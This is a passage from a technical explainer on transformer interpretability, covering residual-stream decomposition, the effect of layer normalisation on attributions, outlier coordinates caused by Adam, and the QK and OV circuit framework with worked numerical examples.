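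This is the best reply to Hewitt, and it works as an account of a single run. But it doesn't justify predictions about interventions, because adding $v$ normally changes the attention patterns and scales that the calculation holds fixed. MLP layers are a further obstacle. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't expand paths through their MLP layers as they had through attention, because those layers use a nonlinear function, GeLU. They could still expand the paths into and out of a neuron, but they would have to work out separately what the neuron does in between.

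Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested one version of the linear approximation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Researchers often measure the importance of an activation by copying it from one prompt into a run on another and seeing how the output changes. This is slow, so a faster method called attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient, as if the rest of the model were linear. The estimates are known to be especially poor for the residual stream, and layer normalisation was a leading suspected cause. But on 480 prompts, the estimates were no more accurate for a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation than for one with it. Other nonlinearities are therefore probably the cause, which supports Hewitt's point about the effects of early changes.

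Hewitt is right about interventions, but the 2021 decomposition still describes exactly what each component contributed to one run. "Additive", which Hewitt also uses, describes the property that makes this possible more accurately than "linear" does.

### Folding layer normalisation into the weights

Even this decomposition requires a fixed normalisation scale. Layer normalisation computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

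where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors of gains and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues showed that everything except the division by $\sigma$ can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), so it can be merged into the next matrix. The gains can be merged too. If they are (2, 1, 0.5) and the next matrix has a row (1, 1, 2), changing that row to (2, 1, 1) gives the same result without them. The next matrix turns the biases into a constant vector, which can join its own biases.

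The division by $\sigma$ remains because $\sigma$ depends on the stream. But $\sigma$ is a single number at each position, so dividing by it scales all the paths through that normalisation by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. Paths through different sets of layers have different factors, which makes them hard to compare, and Elhage and colleagues regarded this as the main downside. They suggested training models with batch normalisation instead, which uses fixed statistics after training and can be folded into the weights completely. But Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalisation performs worse in language models.

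### When a positive contribution lowers the logit

Treating the scale as fixed can give a contribution the wrong sign. In the previous section's example, the final stream was (0, 2, 1), of which the head contributed (0, 2, 0), and the candidate token's unembedding vector was (1, 1, 2). Suppose the model divides the stream by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate, before unembedding it. Many recent models use this simpler form of layer normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean.

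| | Final stream | Dot product with (1, 1, 2) | Root mean square | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head's output | (0, 2, 1) | 4 | 1.29 | 3.10 |
| Without the head's output | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.58 | 3.46 |

Holding the divisor fixed at 1.29 attributes 2 / 1.29 = 1.55 of the logit of 3.10 to the head. But without the head, the logit would have been 3.46, so the head lowers it. The head's output makes the whole stream longer, and the larger divisor shrinks the other contributions from 3.46 to 1.55, a loss of 1.91 that outweighs the 1.55 the head adds. If the only other candidate token has an unembedding vector of zeros, so that its logit is always 0, the head lowers this token's probability from 97.0% to 95.7%.

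This also happens in trained models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines how models compensate when researchers remove a component. One case is a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The attention and MLP layers in each block of this model work in parallel, so only the final normalisation could respond to the head's removal. Yet setting the head's output to zero could increase the model's logit difference even when the head's direct effect was positive.

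Baroni and colleagues measured the error caused by treating the scale as fixed in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they used a fixed scale to calculate the head's contribution to the correct token's logit, then compared this with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). This figure may overstate the harm to conclusions about predictions, because an error in a single logit can include a shift shared by all the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Still, the error is large enough that researchers should check an important attribution by removing the component.

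Some neurons may work mainly through the scale. The final MLP layer of GPT-2 contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits nearly equally. An attribution that holds the scale fixed would therefore show them having almost no effect on the choice of token. Yet when Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of them in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the model's loss increased. Doing the same in a version without layer normalisation had no effect, which suggests that these neurons adjust the model's confidence by changing the scale.

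### Removing layer normalisation from trained models

One remedy for the varying scale is to remove it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time and let the model recover before changing the next, because removing all the steps at once damaged the model irreparably. They also added a penalty that kept the scale similar across token positions.

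In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) instead removed all the chosen normalisation steps together, gradually blending each one into a fixed rescaling. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for models with ordinary fine-tuning, and how much each removal method increased it.

| GPT-2 size | Loss with layer normalisation | Increase: all removed (Baroni and colleagues) | Increase: all removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | Increase: all but the final one removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
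|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 2.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Large | 2.62 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XL | 2.48 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

These increases are small. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) also reports a small increase, 0.0087, after removing all 25 normalisation steps from a modified model the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani wanted a model simple enough for a solver to prove properties of its circuits. The result comes from a single run, and the removal included 5,000 extra training steps, which may have hidden some of the increase.

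Once the final normalisation is gone, no varying divisor remains, so the fixed-scale attribution is algebraically exact and the error that Baroni and colleagues measured falls from 49% to zero. But the attributions are exact for the new model, which differs from the original in other ways. Baroni and colleagues found their models noticeably overconfident. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, their version of GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned model with layer normalisation, because its loss was extremely high on a few sequences. The versions that Kanavalau and colleagues trained didn't have this problem, with losses of 2.53 and 2.65. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using their models as stand-ins for the originals.

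Kanavalau and colleagues also found that without the final normalisation, a model that already favours the right token can keep reducing its loss by making the stream longer, which scales up all the logits. To remove that normalisation, they therefore needed an extra penalty to keep the stream near a target length. When they trained models from scratch, the most reliable option was to keep the final normalisation and remove the rest. This makes paths inside the model easier to compare, but the final normalisation's divisor still distorts attributions to the logits.

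The largest model in these experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the downside for current large models is unknown.

### Designs in which the plain sum fails

Post-norm designs, such as the 2017 transformer, normalise the stream itself after each addition. *BERT Busters* (2021) notes that BERT's layers also end with a normalisation. Leaving out means, gains and biases, and writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the divisors after the first two layers, the stream is

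$$x^{(2)} = \frac{x^{(0)} + f_1}{s_1 s_2} + \frac{f_2}{s_2}.$$

The residual stream is no longer a plain sum, because every later normalisation rescales what is already in it. If we hold the divisors fixed, the stream can still be written as a weighted sum, but the weights change from input to input.

Kanavalau and colleagues also mention Peri-LN, a design with normalisation on both sides of each layer. The plain sum holds in this design because each layer's output is normalised before the addition. But the contribution is no longer linear in the layer's neurons, which is the situation Hewitt's formula describes.

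### The claim that the stream has no privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues also concluded from linearity that the residual stream has no privileged basis. A basis is privileged if something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. This is true of the neurons in an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, but no such function acts on the residual stream.

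Their argument is that one can rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour. Choose any rotation matrix $R$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, so that the stream becomes $Rx$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx,$$

and every layer receives what it received before. The predictions are the same, but the coordinates are completely different. In two dimensions, a rotation by 45 degrees turns a feature stored as (1, 0) into one stored as (0.71, 0.71). It would therefore make little sense to ask what the 300th coordinate of the stream represents. Dividing by the root mean square doesn't affect the argument, because rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged.

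The argument is valid, but it shows only that each model has countless equivalent versions with different axes. Finding out which version training produces takes experiments, and there was already evidence that some axes stand out. Seven months before the 2021 paper, *BERT Busters* reported that disabling a few coordinates in BERT's layer outputs seriously damaged the model's performance, even though this changed less than 0.0001% of its parameters. GPT-2 had similar coordinates, though the effect of disabling them varied between models.

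The researcher Tim Dettmers later found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. This prompted an Anthropic study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, they found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of the stream should look like draws from a normal distribution, but the kurtosis in the trained model was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

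### The search for a cause

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first suspected layer normalisation, which scales each coordinate by its own gain. They trained a model with a version that had a single gain for the whole vector and didn't subtract the mean, but the outliers remained. They then considered rounding errors, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. A model that used a different random rotation every time a layer read from or wrote to the stream had a stream kurtosis of about 3 and trained as well as the original, so transformers don't need a special basis to work well.

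That left Adam, the standard algorithm for training transformers, as the most likely cause. Adam keeps running statistics for each parameter and uses them to scale that parameter's update. On its first step, it moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam takes a step of length 1 (in units of the learning rate) along the first axis. If the problem is rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Adam's step becomes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Ordinary gradient descent would take a step of the same length in both cases. Adam's behaviour therefore depends on the choice of axes, although the model's doesn't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not train a model without Adam, and they called their conclusion provisional because a mechanism they hadn't identified might also be at work.

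In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus ran that test on a model with 12 million parameters. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They considered this result conclusive.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) also found that Adam matters, but their results complicate the explanation. They designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's statistics and then rotates the updates back. They also modified the softmax so that a head's attention weights don't have to add up to one. The table shows some of their results for models with 130 million parameters.

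| Training algorithm | Gains in the normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared | modified | 5 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 323 |

Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when the other two changes were in place. With an ordinary softmax, the remaining outliers were probably concentrated at the first token. In a longer run at this size, the kurtosis there was 446, compared with 20 at the other positions. The result for the gains is harder to reconcile with the 2021 argument. A finished model can do without separate gains because they can be folded into the next matrix, but during training they are separate parameters, each tied to one coordinate. The runs with a shared gain show that Adam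 is enough to cause outliers, but it isn't the only cause, and a standard transformer's gains give its axes a special role during training.

Other work also finds that Adam depends on axes, although not those of the residual stream in particular. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after a random rotation of a model's entire parameter space. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that rotating the stream does no harm, because rotating all the parameters together also mixes weights from different layers. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied rotations inside attention heads, where rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged. Two transformers that initially differed only by such rotations, and so computed the same function, began to diverge at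 Adam's first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. In theory, the two models would have stayed equivalent under gradient descent or a newer algorithm called Muon. Models trained with Muon might therefore have weaker outliers in their residual streams, at least if their normalisation has no gain for each coordinate.

The 2021 claim should be worded more narrowly. A transformer's predictions don't depend on the choice of axes for its residual stream, but the usual way of training one often makes some axes special. The 2023 study also uses "privileged basis" for axes that training makes special, while the original definition covered only those made special by the architecture.

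It is less clear whether the special coordinates mean anything. *S2D* (2026) describes their extreme size as mostly a by-product of the training algorithm. OrthoAdam supports this, since models trained with it lack the outliers and still predict text about as well. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a strong correlation between the size of these coordinates for a token and how often that token appeared in training. Disabling them also badly damaged BERT. These findings can all be true, because a model may come to rely on a coordinate that a differently trained model would not need.

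## QK and OV circuits: where a head attends and what it moves

An attention head determines how much each position attends to each earlier position and what information to move between them. The usual description spreads these two jobs across four weight matrices and three vectors per token. Elhage and colleagues rewrote this description so that each job has a single matrix.

### From four matrices to two

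Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into the score for position $i$ drawing from position $j$ gives

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The last expression no longer contains the queries and keys. It is a bilinear form, a function that takes two vectors and returns a number, and is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

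Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the head's queries and keys have only one. Let $W_Q = (1, 0, 1)$ and $W_K = (0, 1, 0)$, so that the query is the sum of the first and third coordinates and the key is the second coordinate. If $x_i = (1, 1, 2)$ and $x_j = (0, 2, 1)$, the query at $i$ is 3, the key at $j$ is 2 and the score is 6. The product matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

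and $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is also 6. Exchanging the two vectors gives a score of 1. The QK matrix is therefore not symmetric in general, and a head can draw strongly from "ship" when it is at "left" but hardly at all from "left" when it is at "ship".

The head's output simplifies in the same way. Because $W_O$ is linear, it can move inside the sum over positions:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

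If the stream vectors are the columns of a matrix $X$, the head's output at all positions is $W_{OV} X A^\top$. Multiplying by $A^\top$ on the right combines vectors from different positions according to the attention pattern, while multiplying by $W_{OV}$ on the left transforms each vector separately. The two multiplications can be done in either order. Elhage and colleagues write this two-sided operation as the tensor product $A \otimes W_{OV}$.

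The QK and OV matrices are the same size, 768 × 768 in the small models, but they work differently. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* stresses that the QK matrix turns two vectors into a number, while the OV matrix turns one vector into another in the same space. McCormick finds the OV product easier to see than the QK product in the usual formulas, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ already act one after the other.

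The QK and OV matrices are each 768 × 768, but their rank is at most $d_{head}$ because each is a product that passes through a short vector of $d_{head}$ numbers. In the example above, $d_{head}$ is 1, so every row of $W_{QK}$ is a multiple of (0, 1, 0). With $d_{head} = 64$, the score depends on at most 64 directions of the stream at the attending position and at most 64 at the other position. The OV matrix likewise reads from at most 64 directions and writes to at most 64.

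A model can get around the rank limit by using two heads with the same attention pattern, and Elhage and colleagues report that models sometimes do this. Since $A \otimes W_{OV}^1 + A \otimes W_{OV}^2 = A \otimes (W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2)$, the two heads act as one head whose OV matrix can have rank up to 128.

### Why only the products matter

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$. Replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$, transposed. Then

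$$(MW_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Every query and key has changed, but every score is the same. In the example, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes the query from 3 to 6 and the key from 2 to 1, so the score is still 6. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that any invertible change to $W_V$ can likewise be cancelled by applying its inverse to $W_O$. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends the query–key case to heads with biases, where the biases must be changed in the same way as the weights. Some position schemes, such as rotary embeddings, allow fewer choices of $M$.

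$W_Q$ and $W_K$ together hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, but specifying a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64 takes only 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208. The standard description therefore has 4,096 redundant parameters, which is exactly the number of entries in $M$.

So the products determine what a head does. The converse also holds for ordinary multi-head attention, where heads with different products behave differently. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) gives a theorem that the only weight transformations that preserve the layer's behavior are reordering the heads and applying one invertible matrix per head to each of the two pairs. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) has a related proof for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. All the heads in a group must then also share $M$, because changing the keys affects them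 all.

The second proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK matrix. The second assumption is necessary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that splitting a head into two with the same QK matrix, and giving 30% of the OV matrix to one and 70% to the other, doesn't change the layer's output. The output then determines only the sum of the two OV matrices. Otherwise, the QK and OV matrices are a good candidate for what a head "really is", and the paper treats them as the head's canonical representation.

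Any measurement of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone is therefore suspect. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows this for gradients, which researchers often use to rank components by importance. If someone multiplies $W_Q$ by 10 and divides $W_K$ by 10, the gradient for $W_Q$ becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for $W_K$ ten times larger. The model still computes the same function, but a ranking of heads by the size of their query gradients may change. Nanda concludes more generally that queries, keys and values are intermediate results and unlikely to be directly interpretable.

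### Three things called a circuit

The combined QK and OV matrices are still hard to interpret because they act on residual stream vectors, whose individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues therefore extended both matrices so that their rows and columns correspond to tokens.

Represent a token by a one-hot vector $t$, which has a one at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Its embedding is then $W_E t$. A head in the first layer reads embeddings, so its score for token $t_i$ attending to token $t_j$ is

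$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \right) t_j.$$

The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. It has a row for every token that might attend and a column for every token it might attend to. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, has a row for every token the model might predict and a column for every token the head might attend to. Each entry is how much the row token's logit changes when the head attends fully to the column token.

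| Name | Formula | Size in the small models | What an entry relates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK matrix | $W_Q^\top W_K$ | 768 × 768 | two stream coordinates |
| OV matrix | $W_O W_V$ | 768 × 768 | two stream coordinates |
| QK circuit | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | about 50,000 × 50,000 | attending token and attended token |
| OV circuit | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | about 50,000 × 50,000 | attended token and predicted token |

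Usage varies. Nanda, a main contributor to the 2021 paper, calls the small product the "QK-circuit" and the vocabulary table the "full QK-circuit". He acknowledges that the paper uses "QK circuit" for the table and warns that the difference could easily cause confusion. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* gives a reason to prefer the small sense in deep models, where heads connect to one another through the stream without $W_E$ or $W_U$. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses the vocabulary sense, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* uses the small one. The formula usually resolves the ambiguity, since one that contains $W_E$ describes a table over the vocabulary.

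Elsewhere in interpretability, "circuit" has another meaning. *mechanistic interpretability part 6* (2025) defines it as a subgraph of the network, with features as nodes and weights as edges, that implements a specific computation. The standard language-model example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary", and researchers have traced that prediction to several classes of attention heads working in sequence. Nanda concedes that the term is "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" in this sense.

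A circuit of this kind can span many layers and include nonlinear steps, whereas the QK and OV circuits belong to a single head and involve only matrix multiplication. Every head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit, even if its weights are random, because both are products of its weight matrices. But the claim that a model has a circuit for indirect objects is empirical, and experiments may refute it.

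### Multiplying out a one-layer model

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, these tables describe nearly everything. Multiplying out the embedding, the heads and the unembedding gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \right) t_j.$$

This is the path expansion of the model. With 12 heads, it has 13 terms: one for each head and one for the direct path, which bypasses the attention layer. The direct path is the only term in the zero-layer model, and it can adjust only bigram statistics (how often one token follows another). Each head's term contains its OV circuit, weighted by an attention pattern from its QK circuit.

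Layer normalisation is easier to handle here than in deeper models because the attention layer's only input is the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues normalised every column of $W_E$ in advance, after which this step can be ignored. The final normalisation still rescales all 13 terms. The paper's models add position vectors only to the queries and keys, so the OV circuit is complete, but the QK circuit omits position's contribution to the attention pattern.

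*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* applies the expansion to a model small enough to inspect in full. The model has one head and a 32-dimensional residual stream. It receives between two and six whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The natural solution is for the QK circuit to find the largest number and the OV circuit to repeat it, and the tables match this. At the last position, higher numbers get higher attention scores, and the OV table has a bright diagonal, meaning that each number raises its own logit most.

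The QK table looked like noise until the calculation included the position vectors that this model adds to the residual stream. It then showed how the head would score any pair of numbers at the chosen positions, without any need to run the model. An attention pattern, by contrast, describes only the input that produced it.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to argue that the two circuits can be studied separately. Suppose we run the model on some text and record every head's attention pattern, then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, every $A^h_{ij}$ in the path expansion is a constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside the final normalisation).

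Suppose the text is "The ship left the", and at the last position a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "ship" and 0.1 on "The". If its OV circuit has entries of 2 from "ship" to "harbour" and −1 from "The" to "harbour", the head adds 0.9·2 + 0.1·(−1) = 1.7 to the logit of "harbour". If "train", whose entry for "harbour" is 0.5, replaces "ship" and the attention pattern stays the same, the head adds 0.9·0.5 + 0.1·(−1) = 0.35.

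The experiment shows that the attending token affects what a head moves only through the attention weights. Two positions that each put a weight of 0.9 on "ship" receive the same vector from it, whatever tokens they hold. In a one-layer model, replacing a head's OV matrix would also leave its attention pattern unchanged, because the head computes the pattern from the embeddings before any head has written to the stream.

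But, as with interventions on the stream, holding the patterns fixed doesn't predict what the model would do in an ordinary run. On "The train left the", the head might put 0.4 of its attention on "train" and 0.6 on "The". It would then add 0.4·0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4 to the logit, so the fixed-pattern calculation would have the wrong sign.

Training also shapes the two circuits together. An OV entry has no effect unless some token attends to its source, and the model that finds the largest number works only because its two circuits fit together. In models with more layers, one head's OV matrix can also change the attention patterns of later heads. Freezing the patterns prevents this, which is useful in experiments. Nanda describes removing one head and recomputing the rest of the model with the old patterns, so that the result excludes any effect of the removal on where other heads attend.

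### Skip-trigrams

Each head's term in the one-layer expansion involves three tokens. The QK circuit relates an earlier token (the source) to the current token (the destination), and the OV circuit relates the source to a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a skip-trigram, adapting "skip-gram" from research on word embeddings, and write it as "A … B C", where any number of tokens may come between A and B. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in", and the head raises the probability of "mind".

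One can find skip-trigrams by fixing a source token and looking up its largest entries in both tables. For instance, Elhage and colleagues found that an earlier "Israel" made "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Most heads used a very large share of their capacity for copying, where the predicted token is the same as the source token or nearly so.

Some copying makes sense only if you know how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialised in such words. At "R", they attended to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph".

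These tables are hard to survey because of their size. One table has about 2.5 billion entries, and 12 heads with two tables each have about 60 billion in total. Elhage and colleagues said they understood the model the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but the tables hold too much for anyone to keep in their head.

Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair. Entries in different rows of a QK circuit are not comparable, because adding the same number to all of one position's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. *Architecture Before the Formula* states this invariance for each head and attending position. Scores of 5 and 4 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 2 and 1. An entry of 5 in one row may therefore mean no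 more attention than an entry of 2 in another. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

The head can't represent every set of skip-trigrams because, roughly, it represents a function $f(a, b, c)$ of source, destination and next token as a product $f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$. For example, to support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", one head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must raise both "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep". Suppose the attention weights are 0.6 from "in" and 0.5 from "at", and the OV entries are 2 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then contributes the following amounts to the logits.

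| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| "at" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The head also boosts "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With these numbers, it boosts "keep … in bay" more than "keep … in mind". Different weights could change the sizes of the boosts, but the ratio between "mind" and "bay" would still be the same in both rows, because the current token only scales the whole row.

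Elhage and colleagues call such side effects skip-trigram bugs and report seeing them often. In another example, from Nanda, a head that supports "one … two three" and "one … four five" must also support "one … four three". He notes that a model can avoid the problem by using a different head for each pattern. The direct path can partly fix the problem by making "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

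The side effects follow from the algebra, but how much they add to the loss has to be measured. Elhage and colleagues had not measured it, though they thought the tradeoff was probably good for the model overall. They also didn't know whether larger models have the same bugs. Researchers dispute whether skip-trigrams fully describe even a one-layer model, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other tokens in the text.

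### An eigenvalue test for copying

Because each head's OV circuit has billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used a single number, based on the circuit's eigenvalues, to indicate whether the head copies. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. When $M$ is an OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, if $v$ has positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones, a positive $\lambda$ means, roughly, that plural words make other plural words more likely and singular words less likely.

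An OV circuit is far too large for a direct calculation of its eigenvalues, but its low rank provides a shortcut. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The circuit is $(W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)$, so one can compute the eigenvalues of $(W_V W_E)(W_U W_O)$ instead, which is only 64 × 64. *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* and Adhikari both give the formula that summarises the result:

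$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix should score near 0, because on average it has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were "significantly copying" by this measure, which agreed with their reading of the expanded weights.

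They were open about the measure's weaknesses. Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, because the eigenvectors may be far from perpendicular. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score. Attending to the first token raises that token's logit by 4, but attending to the second adds 3 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from the second's. The head favours the first token whichever one it attends to, so it isn't really copying. The matrix's eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (3, −2), are only about 11 degrees apart.

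The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, in this case 3. A positive total therefore means that tokens raise their own logits on average, though some tokens may not. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as the diagonal itself, or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These mostly agreed for their heads. They thought none of the measures was a fully robust definition, and kept the eigenvalue measure as strong but not conclusive evidence.

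"Copying" has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads clearly copy some information, but they don't reproduce individual tokens.

Adhikari applied the same test to models trained on a symbolic version of the "John and Mary" task, with six names and two sentence templates. A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model always chose the correct name, but the training data contained all 60 possible sequences, so this doesn't show whether it would generalize to new ones. One head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's.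 Adding the two outputs mostly cancels the incorrect name. The eigenvalues of the OV circuits fit this account, since the first head looks like a copying head and the second has a mix of positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts.

Adhikari also used the test on the QK circuits, where it is less informative. The first head's main eigenvalues are about −5.2 and the complex pair 2.3 ± 1.6i. Their sum is −0.6 and their sizes add up to 10.8, so the score is −0.06. The second head scores −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression. But the model makes its prediction only at the final token, which is the same marker in every sequence. In a one-layer model, that prediction depends on only one of the eight rows of each QK circuit, while the eigenvalues depend on all eight. That row, with the position vectors included, would be better evidence of where the head attends.

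## What the QK and OV matrices leave out

Researchers now use QK and OV matrices to describe heads in much larger models than those of 2021. They often assume that an entry in a QK or OV circuit has a meaning that doesn't depend on the input text, that a head uses the same QK matrix at every distance between tokens, that each head does one job, and that a single matrix reveals something about the algorithm. Researchers have challenged all four assumptions, and some of their objections are more serious than others.

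### Competition in the softmax

The 2021 paper described one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind". Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2023 that this is false as a mathematical claim. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others.

Suppose a source token has a score of 2 and an OV effect of +4 on some logit, and the only other token has a score of 0 and no effect. The source's attention weight is $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$, so the head adds 3.52 to the logit. If we add a third token with a score of 5 and no effect, the source's weight falls to $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + e^5) = 0.047$, and the head adds only 0.19, although neither the QK nor the OV table has changed. A long text can also lower the source's weight, even without a high-scoring token.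 If the original example had 100 tokens with a score of 0 and no effect instead of one, the head would add 0.28.

The QK circuit fixes the ratio between two attention weights. In all three cases, the source gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention as a neutral token, but the source's share of the total attention depends on everything else in the text.

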